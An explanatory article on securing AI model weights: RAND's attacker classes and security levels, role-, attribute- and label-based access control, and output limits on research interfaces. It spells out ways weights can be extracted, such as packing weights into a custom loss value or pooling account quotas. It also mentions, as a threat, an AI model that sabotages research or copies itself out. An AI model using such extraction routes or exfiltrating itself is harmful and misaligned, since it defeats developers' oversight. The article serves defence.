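# Access control for AI model weights and training data: who is let in, and how refused attempts are measured

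## What is protected, and against whom

Access control for AI models is the set of rules and technical checks a developer uses to decide who may copy, change or use a trained model, and who may see its training data. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security. A trained model is a set of files that can cost more than a hundred million dollars to produce but little to run, and a copy works as well as the original. Developers guard these files as property. Governments have also taken an interest, because a capable model could help malicious users with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

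### Weights, checkpoints and training data

A large language model consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicts it, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. What the trained model can do depends on the final values of its weights. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage.

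*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights first. Building a leading model takes vast amounts of data, engineering and computing power; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that work and expense, and needs only the architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and chips to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since many engineers must know it and one of them could leak it from memory. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

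A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that engineers save partway through training. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to run published models, suggests saving checkpoints in case training stops and checking the model's output at each one. In TensorFlow, a common software library for building models, a checkpoint stores only the weight values, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, so forgotten checkpoints are a security risk. RAND listed leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies among the duplicates that an attacker can take even when the main copy is well guarded.

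Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. It is harder to restrict access to than weights, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so other people hold it too. This is one reason RAND concentrated on weights. Training data also needs protection from tampering, since someone who can alter it before training can damage the resulting model. *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025) on protecting data centres, counts this form of sabotage among the newer threats. Permission to change the data therefore needs as much care as permission to read it.

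RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: the training run, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, public service through an API (an interface that lets customers' programs send requests), and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. The weights become more exposed from the first setting to the last. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) described training as the contained phase, when the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model goes into public use, the developer loads many copies of a fixed checkpoint into the memory of rented chips in other companies' data centres, where they stay for as long as the service runs. The developer still controls the software but no longer has physical control of the hardware. Thiergart said in May 2025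 that AI researchers also sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. The theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it, and the thief can make more copies on machines the developer cannot reach. A developer that runs a model itself can close an abusive account or repair a weak safeguard, but it has neither option with a stolen copy. Thiergart pointed out that a thief can also remove safety fine-tuning, the late stage of training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

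In 2024, RAND wrote that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as theft. The second is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

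### Three kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean three different things. The most complete is holding a copy of the weights on hardware one controls. A holder can run the model without limits or monitoring, retrain it and pass it on. Someone who steals the weights has this access, and a customer who runs the model on their own premises may have nearly as much.

A developer's researchers need to run computations on a model to fine-tune it or test it for dangerous abilities, but they seldom need a copy of the weights. RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so a developer can have staff work through software that makes the weights harder to copy.

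Most users send questions to a model that someone else runs and get back answers, without receiving the weights. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token, or let customers fine-tune their own version. RAND identified two attacks that are still possible with this limited access: model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs the weights from a large number of answers, and distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on those answers. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component, the embedding matrix, of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

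The differences matter when a company reports that it has refused someone access, because that person may have been an employee trying to open the weight files or a customer trying to open a chat window from an unsupported country.

Access control does not apply to openly published weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer decide who has it, and RAND noted that securing particular copies no longer has any value.

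### From a request to a decision

Suppose an engineer wants to run a safety test on a new model. The engineer proves their identity with a credential, such as a password, hardware key, session token or API key. The system uses it for authentication, which the US standards agency NIST defines as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". IEEE's reference entry *Authentication* explains that authorisation then determines what an authenticated person or program may do. The system can therefore confirm the engineer's identity and still refuse the request.

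NIST's *least privilege* entry states that a system should restrict each user to the minimum access that the assigned task requires. The engineer should therefore have permission to run the test but not to download the weights. The principle also covers programs, so an automated job that loads the model every night should have limits as tight as a person's. These limits exist largely to prevent exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), repeating NIST's wording, defines as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system".

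The weights can leak even when both checks work as designed. A thief with the engineer's password passes authentication as the engineer, and a dishonest engineer passes both checks under their own name.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Before 2024, AI companies had begun to publish safety policies that promised stronger security for more capable models, but the policies lacked concrete plans. To supply a shared vocabulary, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors (ways to get at the weights) in nine categories.

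| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Forging credentials through a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Taking a less secure copy |
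| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with a supplier's software |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Many of these attacks would never produce a refused request. An attacker can copy a forgotten checkpoint from an open server without going through an access check, and a bribed employee with the right permissions would pass the check. RAND also stressed that spending money on defenses against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

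To be on RAND's list, an attack needed either evidence of real use or support from experts who judged it likely or knew of secret cases. RAND did not want to rely on known incidents alone, because sophisticated intrusions often go undiscovered for years. The experts then scored each attack's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. A score describes a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, and the chance of a success grows with repeated attempts. If ten independent operations each had a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

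RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions in full.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
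|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
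| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The scale ranks operations, so the same intelligence agency can appear at OC4 for a routine operation and at OC5 for one that is its government's top priority. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that level unachievable for the time being.

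For access control, the important boundary is between SL2 and SL3, because the threat model for SL2 excludes insiders and the one for SL3 covers them. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. It put them in the same class as criminal syndicates because it estimated that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. Limits on what insiders can do also hamper outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Thiergart guessed in May 2025, without published evidence, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

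Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND's experts thought a system would need. RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly mount the attack it guards against. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered the lists as guidance, not as a compliance standard, so a developer can adopt the levels without the lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one company aligns itself with RAND's goals and principles but not with the concrete measures. A company that uses "SL3" in a document may therefore be describing the attackers it hopes to stop without committing to RAND's measures for stopping them.

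Later work has adopted and extended this framework. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by making covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the framework to algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind a model, and identified 44 attack vectors and defined a parallel set of five levels. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories.

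*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the top level would require in practice. It assumes the same attacker, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. RAND considered only the theft of weights, but the draft also covers research software, the data that goes into models and the models' outputs, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. It also adds a new kind of insider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to help with that threat, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

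## How a system decides who gets in: roles, attributes and clearance levels

A hypothetical developer has 800 staff and one large model, whose finished weights fill 1 terabyte (TB). A researcher wants to fine-tune a checkpoint, and the company's software has to decide whether to authorise the job. It can base the decision on the researcher's role, on attributes such as project and location, or on a clearance level. It can also combine all three and let the job run only if every check passes.

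### The path of a request

NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* divides the software that handles a request into components with separate jobs. In the researcher's case they would work like this:

1. Before any request arrives, security staff write the rules in a policy administration point, a tool for creating, testing and storing policies.
2. The researcher logs on with a password and a hardware key and starts the fine-tuning job, which asks the storage system for the checkpoint.
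3. A policy enforcement point intercepts the request. It controls the file but does not make the decision.
4. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy decision point, which looks up the rules for that checkpoint.
5. If the rules depend on facts missing from the request, such as the researcher's current project, the decision point fetches them from a policy information point, which may draw on personnel records.
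6. The decision point returns "allow" or "deny", and the enforcement point opens the file or reports an error.
7. The system writes a log entry with the time, user, action, file and decision.

Errors can arise well before step 6. Policies usually start as ordinary sentences, such as "only people working on the model may open its checkpoints", and someone has to turn them into rules that a machine can apply. NIST warns that such sentences can be ambiguous. For instance, a company lawyer who reviews the model's licence may or may not count as "working on the model". The decision point will apply the rule writer's interpretation, even if the writer didn't notice making one.

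To avoid delays, a system may keep its own copy of each user's attributes. A researcher who leaves the project then keeps access until the system updates that copy. NIST notes that a system that decides by attributes can also lose accountability unless it ties each decision to a particular user.

RAND's *Access Controls* repeats advice from OWASP, a project which publishes software security guidance, that developers should deny access by default, check permissions on every request, and verify that the checks happen in the right place. The location matters because an enforcement point protects only the routes that run through it, so it doesn't protect stray copies on other servers.

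### Roles

A simple policy is to attach to each file a list of the people who may open it. Someone has to remember to take people off the list, and NIST observes that users accumulate privileges when nobody does. Many systems let each file's owner decide who goes on the list, which is called discretionary access control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, objected that employees often do not own the information they work with. A hospital doctor may prescribe medicine but should not be able to give that power to a nurse. By the same reasoning, a researcher who saves a checkpoint should not choose who else may copy it, because the checkpoint belongs to the company.

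Their alternative was role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles and gives people roles. A user can carry out a transaction only if three conditions hold:

1. The user has an active role.
2. The active role is among the user's authorised roles.
3. The transaction is among those authorised for the active role.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a system can add further limits. Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave the example of a trainee who holds the supervisor role but may use only some of its powers.

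They used "transaction" to mean a program together with the data it acts on. A bank teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one may need to read and write the same files, but they run different programs. This distinction is useful for model weights because testing a model and copying it both involve reading the same 1 TB. Permission to "read the weights" therefore allows both, while permission to "run the test program on the weights" allows only testing.

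Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the idea a fuller mathematical form. Their base model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users have which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many, so one person can have several roles and several roles can share a permission. A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of their roles in it. The session then has every permission of every active role:

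permissions(s) = ⋃ {p | (p, r) ∈ PA}, taken over all roles r active in session s.

The hypothetical developer has five relevant roles. The 490 employees outside these roles, in departments such as sales and legal, have no access to any of these assets. The 30 outside contractors are not counted among the developer's 800 staff.

| Role | People | Raw data | Filtered data | Checkpoints | Final weights | Logs |
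|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | 60 | Read, change | Read, change | None | None | None |
| Researcher | 200 | None | Read | Run, fine-tune | Run | None |
| Serving engineer | 40 | None | None | None | Run, copy to servers | None |
| Security auditor | 10 | None | None | None | None | Read, delete |
| Outside contractor | 30 | None | Read | None | None | None |

"Logs" means the records of access decisions. Auditors can delete entries because the company clears out old ones each year.

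The table contains 13 permissions. If each person has one role, there are also 340 user assignments, for a total of 353 entries to maintain. Granting the same permissions to each person directly would take 1,170 entries. Roles also make changes easier, since an administrator can move someone from research to serving by removing one role and adding another. Sandhu and colleagues cited a NIST study of 28 organisations which indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership, so most of the routine work is adding and removing people.

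Their extended models add role hierarchies and constraints. In a hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of junior ones, so a physician might be allowed to do everything a general health-care provider can. Constraints let an administrator forbid certain arrangements, for example by capping the number of people in a role or requiring someone to join a project before taking a testing role within it.

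*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined this work into a common specification. NIST records that a US standards committee adopted the proposal in 2004 as INCITS 359. The proposal required every system to show which users have a role, but it did not require systems to list a role's permissions, because many well-accepted products could not do so. An administrator using such a product can see that an engineer has a role but cannot get a full list of what the role allows.

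### What one extra role can do

Suppose the developer's service fails one weekend and a serving engineer needs the logs to find out why. An administrator gives the engineer the security auditor role. The service is running again by Monday, but nobody takes the role away.

The engineer can now copy the final weights and delete the record of the copying. Neither role alone allows both actions, and nobody at the company decided to let anyone do both. The administrator meant only to let the engineer read the logs, but the role also included permission to delete them. If the engineer does both, the system will allow every step, and the log will contain no refused attempts for anyone to investigate.

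The developer's five roles form only 10 pairs, which someone could review in an afternoon. Sandhu and colleagues wrote that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles. A system with 1,000 roles has 499,500 pairs.

The standard remedy is separation of duties, a rule that no single person may perform every step of a sensitive process. Ferraiolo and colleagues expressed the static version as a pair (role set, n), which means no user may have n or more roles from the set. With the rule ({serving engineer, security auditor}, 2), the system would have rejected the weekend assignment. However, someone has to foresee which roles are dangerous to combine, and the rule would also have denied the engineer the logs during the outage.

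Ferraiolo and Kuhn recognised that static rules can be too rigid for a business. They described a dynamic version in which the same person may both initiate and authorise payments, but may not authorise a payment they initiated. At the developer, this rule would let the engineer delete other people's log entries but not their own. The 2001 proposal defined dynamic separation differently, as a limit on which roles a user may activate together. If the limit applies only within a single session, the engineer could copy the weights in a morning session and delete the record in an afternoon one. Whether "dynamic separation of duties" protects a company against this theft therefore depends on the definition its software uses.

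A role hierarchy can create the same problem without an extra assignment. If the company adds a head of infrastructure role above both serving engineer and security auditor, whoever holds it inherits both sets of permissions. Sandhu and colleagues thought organisations might sometimes accept this and let them choose. Ferraiolo and colleagues prevented it by counting inherited roles as well as assigned ones. Neither version works if one person has two user accounts, because the software treats the accounts as two people.

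The company could also split the auditor role into a log reader and a log cleaner, and give the engineer only the log reader role. That is probably the best fix in this case, but splitting roles often enough produces too many of them. Suppose access to filtered data should depend on which of five projects a researcher belongs to, whether they are in the office, and whether they have completed privacy training. Using roles alone, the company would need 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 versions of "researcher". NIST calls this growth "role explosion".

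### Attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids the extra roles by putting the conditions into a rule. NIST defines it as a method that grants or denies requests according to the attributes of the user, the attributes of the object, the environment and a set of policies. Environmental conditions include the time, the user's location and the current threat level. A rule for the developer's contractors might allow a request if all of the following are true:

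- the user is an outside contractor whose contract has not ended;
- the user wants to read a batch of filtered data;
- the batch belongs to the user's project;
- the request comes from a laptop that the company manages.

When a new contractor arrives, the company records the person's project and contract dates without changing the rule. Access ends automatically when the contract does. A similar rule could have let the serving engineer read the logs until Monday. NIST treats lists and roles as special cases of ABAC, since a list checks one attribute, identity, and RBAC checks another, role.

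The system can make correct decisions only if the attributes are accurate. Different departments often maintain them; for example, security may manage clearances while human resources manages names. If a manager ends a contract early and nobody updates the record, the rule will keep letting the contractor in. Organisations also use different words for the same thing. NIST gives the example of a "Job Lead" who needs information from an organisation that calls the equivalent position "Task Lead". The same mismatch could easily occur between a developer and its contractors' employer. Anyone who can edit these records can in effect grant access without changing the rules or the files, so the records need protection as well.

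ABAC also makes it harder to find out who has access. Under RBAC, an auditor can list everyone who can copy the final weights by finding the roles with that permission and then the people in those roles. An ABAC rule grants permissions only indirectly, so the auditor has to test it against every person in every relevant circumstance. Ten yes-or-no attributes can occur in 1,024 combinations, and the list of people with access may be different the next day. If enough rules overlap, it may be impossible to say with confidence what the whole policy permits.

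Although roles make it easier to see who has access now, attributes make it easier to see why. NIST reasonably points out that an auditor can compare a requirement such as "only trained staff may view medical records" directly with an attribute rule, whereas checking it against a long list of names or roles is difficult and costly.

NIST also warns that ABAC can cost more than it is worth, and suggests starting with a limited set of files. For the invented developer, roles look adequate for the final weights, because only two groups use them and their reasons for doing so are stable. Attributes suit the contractors, whose projects and dates keep changing. RAND reports that OWASP advises preferring attributes to roles "where appropriate". RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends role-based and privilege-based controls for model weights.

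### Clearance levels and compartments

A data engineer with permission to read the raw data could save a copy in a folder that contractors can open. A role or attribute rule may control who opens the original, but it does not by itself control where the contents go next. Clearance systems also try to control where the contents go, by labelling people, programs and files and limiting how information moves between labels.

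*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) presents a mathematical model for military and government computers. It counts access as unauthorised if the reader lacks the appropriate clearance or has no need to know the information. Each label therefore has two parts, a level (such as secret or top secret) and a set of categories, which are often project names. A combination of categories is called a compartment. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

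Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, set out the two main rules in a simplified form. If λ(s) is the label of a running program and λ(o) the label of a file, then:

- No reading up: the program may read the file only if λ(s) dominates λ(o).
- No writing down: the program may write to the file only if λ(o) dominates λ(s).

Suppose the developer labels its medical training records (secret, {Medical}) and its final weights (secret, {Weights}). A data engineer cleared for (secret, {Medical}) can read the records but cannot open the weights, because the clearance has the required level but lacks the Weights category. A file that combines material from both must be labeled (secret, {Medical, Weights}). It is much less obvious how to label the weights of a model trained on the records.

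The rule against writing to a lower level is aimed at malicious software. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is trustworthy, but he uses a text editor written by Harry that secretly copies the file to where Harry can read it. Under the two rules, an editor running at the secret level cannot write to an unclassified file, and one running at the unclassified level cannot read Tom's file. People are not restricted this way, because they are trusted not to leak. Someone cleared for secret material can log on at the unclassified level and write an unclassified document.

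Applied strictly, the same rule would stop the developer from offering its model to the public. The serving software reads secret weights and sends answers to customers with no clearance, which counts as writing down. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) added an exemption for trusted subjects, meaning programs shown not to cause the kind of leak the rule is meant to prevent. The developer would have to exempt its serving software. That program handles the most valuable file and receives requests from strangers, so the company would lose the rule's protection where it most needs it and would rely on how well engineers had checked that one program.

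Rigid labels also cause problems over time. If a developer wants to publish an old model, for example, someone must be able to lower its label. McLean (1987) argued that a security model that never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive. But anyone who can change labels can also get around the rules, so the developer has to control that permission as carefully as access to the weights.

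Even if every label is right, the rules don't stop information moving between two people with the same clearance. A program can also leak information indirectly, for instance by varying how much memory it uses in a pattern that another program can observe. Sandhu reported that such covert channels could carry several million bits per second if nobody tried to limit them. At 3 million bits per second, sending out 1 TB of weights would take about a month.

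The original rules also protect secrecy better than accuracy, since an unclassified program may write to a secret file and damage it. Some systems therefore allow programs to write only at their own level. Another model, by Biba, reverses the direction of flow and keeps unreliable information out of reliable files. This could help protect training data from tampering, but applied strictly it would also forbid training a trusted model on text from the open web. The developer would need another exemption, for a filtering step that it trusted to turn unreliable text into reliable text.

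### False allows and false denies

Whichever method a system uses, each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | The request should be allowed | The request should be refused |
|---|---|---|
| The system allows it | Correct allow | False allow |
| The system refuses it | False deny | Correct deny |

Whether the system should have allowed a request depends on the standard used. Letting the serving engineer delete a log entry is a correct allow under the company's written rules, because the auditor role permits it, but a false allow given what the company wanted. A test that compares decisions only with the written rules can find faulty software but not a faulty rule. The more useful standard, though harder to apply, is what the people responsible for the weights would decide if they knew all the facts.

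The two error rates have different denominators:

- False allow rate = false allows ÷ all requests that should be refused
- False deny rate = false denies ÷ all requests that should be allowed

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models that decide access themselves wrongly allow or deny requests. The researchers invented organisations with 20 roles and trained models on examples of requests that each role could and could not make. In one set of tests, six BERT-type classifiers, which are small and relatively old language models, allowed between 18 and 58 per cent of the requests they should have refused, but denied only 4 to 7 per cent of legitimate requests. The most accurate classifier made the right decision 90 per cent of the time but still allowed 19 per cent of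 the requests it should have refused, so a single accuracy figure can hide how often a model makes the more dangerous error.

These classifiers had to infer a policy from examples, whereas an ordinary RBAC system looks up an exact entry in a table. Its errors come mostly from wrong entries, like the auditor role that nobody removed. The results do suggest that a developer should not rely on a small language model alone to guard anything valuable.

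Tightening a rule usually keeps out more intruders but also refuses more legitimate users. If the developer accepts requests only from company laptops, it will stop some people who have stolen a password, but it will also lock out a researcher whose laptop is being repaired. The developer faces the same choice when the personnel database goes offline. A system that denies by default may shut out all 200 researchers, while one that allows by default may let in people who no longer work there.

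The right balance between false allows and false denies depends on what each would cost. Let p be the probability that a request is illegitimate, A the cost of a false allow and D the cost of a false deny. Refusing is cheaper on average when pA > (1 − p)D, or p > D ÷ (A + D). Suppose a wrong refusal wastes $100 of a researcher's time, and losing the weights would cost $100 million, a plausible price for training a leading model. The system should then refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being illegitimate. Hardly any check could give that much assurance, so a developer that followed the calculation literally would refuse almost everyone.

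The calculation also leaves out how people react to refusals, which can lead a very strict rule to cause false allows elsewhere. Staff who cannot do their work ask for broader roles, and a busy administrator may agree, as happened in the weekend outage. Staff may also keep private copies of files to avoid the checks.

The developer can instead make each permission less dangerous. If a researcher can run the weights but cannot copy them, a false allow might cost $10,000 in misused computing time rather than $100 million. The threshold then rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred, which ordinary checks are much more likely to meet.

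## Who may work with the weights, and how copying is limited

It is hard to let a researcher run a model without letting them copy it, because the program that runs the model has to load the weights, and a person who controls that program can usually save them elsewhere. The benchmarks in RAND's 2024 report restrict access in stages. At SL1 and SL2, a developer limits who can open the weight files and where it stores them. From SL3 upwards, hardly anyone may open them directly.

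### SL1 and SL2: who can open the files

At SL1, the developer gives access to the weights only to "relevant subgroups of employees", and a log records which account opened them and when. RAND describes a small number of predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT, so every engineer might be able to open the weights. Staff log on with a password and a second factor, usually a text message or an app. The company trusts them to keep sensitive files on company devices, including laptops. If a researcher copies the weights to a work laptop and then to a private drive, the log shows only that the account opened the file.

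At SL2, the weights may exist only on servers with built-in access control and encryption. The developer also restricts what RAND calls sensitive interactions: opening the weights, working on code that can open them, and changing any code or settings that affect the system's security. Security changes are included because someone who can edit the access rules can give themselves access.

For each sensitive interaction, an employee must be on the company's internal network or connect to it through an encrypted link. They must also use a hardware security key each time, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. The key is a small device that proves the user's identity cryptographically, so there is no code for a fake login page to collect. The system stores a record that nobody can edit, which would have survived in the earlier example of the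 serving engineer who kept an auditor's powers.

SL2 does much less to limit how many people have access, which can still extend to the whole team developing a model. Researchers may copy the weights to another server if the new copy has the same protection, and the developer must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. RAND's controls for the AI lifecycle also include regular backups of the weights in secure locations, and each backup is another complete copy to guard.

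A member of the development team could still read the weights on a server and send them out. SL2 is not designed to stop this, because its threat model excludes insiders.

### SL3: no direct reading

At SL3, even authorised staff may not read any copy of the weights directly. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that aren't used for anything less secure, and staff reach them only through permitted interfaces that make copying difficult. No outside service has access. Permissions expire and people who still need them have to renew them, a rule that alone would have removed the serving engineer's extra role.

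Sensitive actions also need other people's consent. Security staff review each one before it takes effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause a significant delay. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, because an engineer who cannot read the weights might otherwise gain access by changing a program that can. The developer also has to close any ways around this multiparty authorisation, which are easy to leave open by accident. For example, code-management software may have a "force submit" option that skips the second approval, or an administrator may be able to edit the files directly on the server.

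RAND sets three ceilings on the number of people:

- 100 may run code of their own on the weights, with a limit on how much output they can take away.
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 may make copies of the weights.

Members of the last group cannot copy the weights at will. If the company needs a full copy for a new data centre, several people must approve that particular copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

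The hypothetical 800-person developer would have to reorganise. It lets 40 serving engineers copy the final weights, which is twice the ceiling. All 200 of its researchers could keep running and fine-tuning models through tightly restricted functions, which have no fixed limit on the number of users, but at most 100 of them could run their own code. Because the ceilings are the same for companies of any size, they would constrain larger companies more.

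The developer may choose among three kinds of permitted interface, and its security team can reject any of them as too weak or add others. Restricting access to permitted interfaces would disrupt a lot of existing work. RAND noted that many current workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, give full access to the weights and so fit none of the three.

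### Reviewed functions

The first kind of interface lets staff call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for extracting the weights. The simplest function accepts text and returns the model's answer. It is the only one the public reaches, indirectly, through a chat service or API.

Reviewers have to consider what a function discloses over many calls. Suppose a model's weights fill 1 TB and each weight takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), so the model has 500 billion weights. An engineer might want a function for debugging that returns the weight at a given position. Each call discloses only 2 bytes, but a program can call the function for every position in turn. At a million calls a second, it would have the entire model in about six days.

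A function that accepts an arbitrary loss has the same flaw, although it is harder to spot. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and researchers often want to design their own. A common form is

L(θ) = prediction error + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²),

where θ₁ to θₙ are the weights and λ is a small constant. The second part discourages large weights, so the software has to let the loss function see them. A dishonest engineer can then submit L(θ) = θ₁ as the "loss", and the system will run the model and report the first weight. The next request uses θ₂. If the system returns the loss as a 64-bit number, the engineer can pack four weights into each reply.

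RAND suggests a safer way to support fine-tuning, with two functions available only to trusted researchers. The first takes numbers x that represent the input, runs the model forwards on the server and returns the final layer's results, f(x). On another machine, the researcher calculates the loss L and its gradients ∂L/∂f, which measure how the loss would change if each result changed slightly. The second function takes these gradients, works backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the input, ∂L/∂x. The researcher can design any loss they like because the code that calculates it never has access to the weights.

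Even these functions reveal some information about the weights. A single-layer model can be written as f(x) = Wx, where W is a grid of weights. A researcher who sends a gradient of 1 for the third output and 0 for the rest gets back the exact third row of W. Real models have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so each reply mixes the effects of a huge number of weights and is much harder to untangle. When RAND described its designs for SL5, it still listed how to prevent extraction through gradients and ordinary outputs as an open question. A certificate that a function is "difficult to abuse" therefore rests on the security team's judgement rather than on a proof.

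### Any code, but little output

For research that needs more freedom, the second kind of interface lets approved staff run any code with access to the weights but limits how much information can leave. RAND describes a server with two connections. One only accepts code and data, and the other returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. With this limit, nobody has to predict every way a researcher might hide weights in the output, because the connection is too slow to carry enough of them.

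The report says a researcher could read "about 100 bits per second" this way, but the conversion is wrong:

400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 889 bits per second.

That is 111 bytes per second, so RAND probably meant bytes. The mistake barely affects the argument, since copying 1 TB at the correct rate would still take 285 years.

A second example, which has more serious problems, gives each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, and at most 50 accounts have one. A single account would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy a 1-terabyte model, but 50 accounts working together would need 20 months.

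A thief might not need the full terabyte either. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size, and the model often still works well. The 50 accounts could take that version in five months. Many large models also consist partly of separate components, called experts, and use only a few for each token. RAND warned that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advised developers to assume that the "effective" size is at most a tenth of the size in memory.

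The report also suggests a general limit on the total output of this type of interface, which should be less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. The table compares the examples for a 1 TB model, assuming that thieves use the whole allowance.

| Limit | Output per year | Full copy (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | A tenth of full size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
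| 1 per cent of the weights a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years | 8 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The quotas are far too high for the 1 per cent limit. A single account slightly exceeds it, and 50 accounts together reach 60 times the limit. Those 50 accounts would comply only if the weights filled 60 TB. The report also allows 100 people to have output-limited access, and if all of them had the 1 GB quota, copying out the 4-bit version would take about ten weeks. A developer that adopted these examples without checking the arithmetic could believe its weights were protected for a century when the quotas protected them for only a few months.

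Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire. Five colluding accounts would need more than four years to copy the 4-bit version, and the model would be old by then. But an intruder who took control of the software that issues the quotas would not need accomplices. The server's total limit is therefore more important than the limit for each person, and it should be based on the effective size of the weights.

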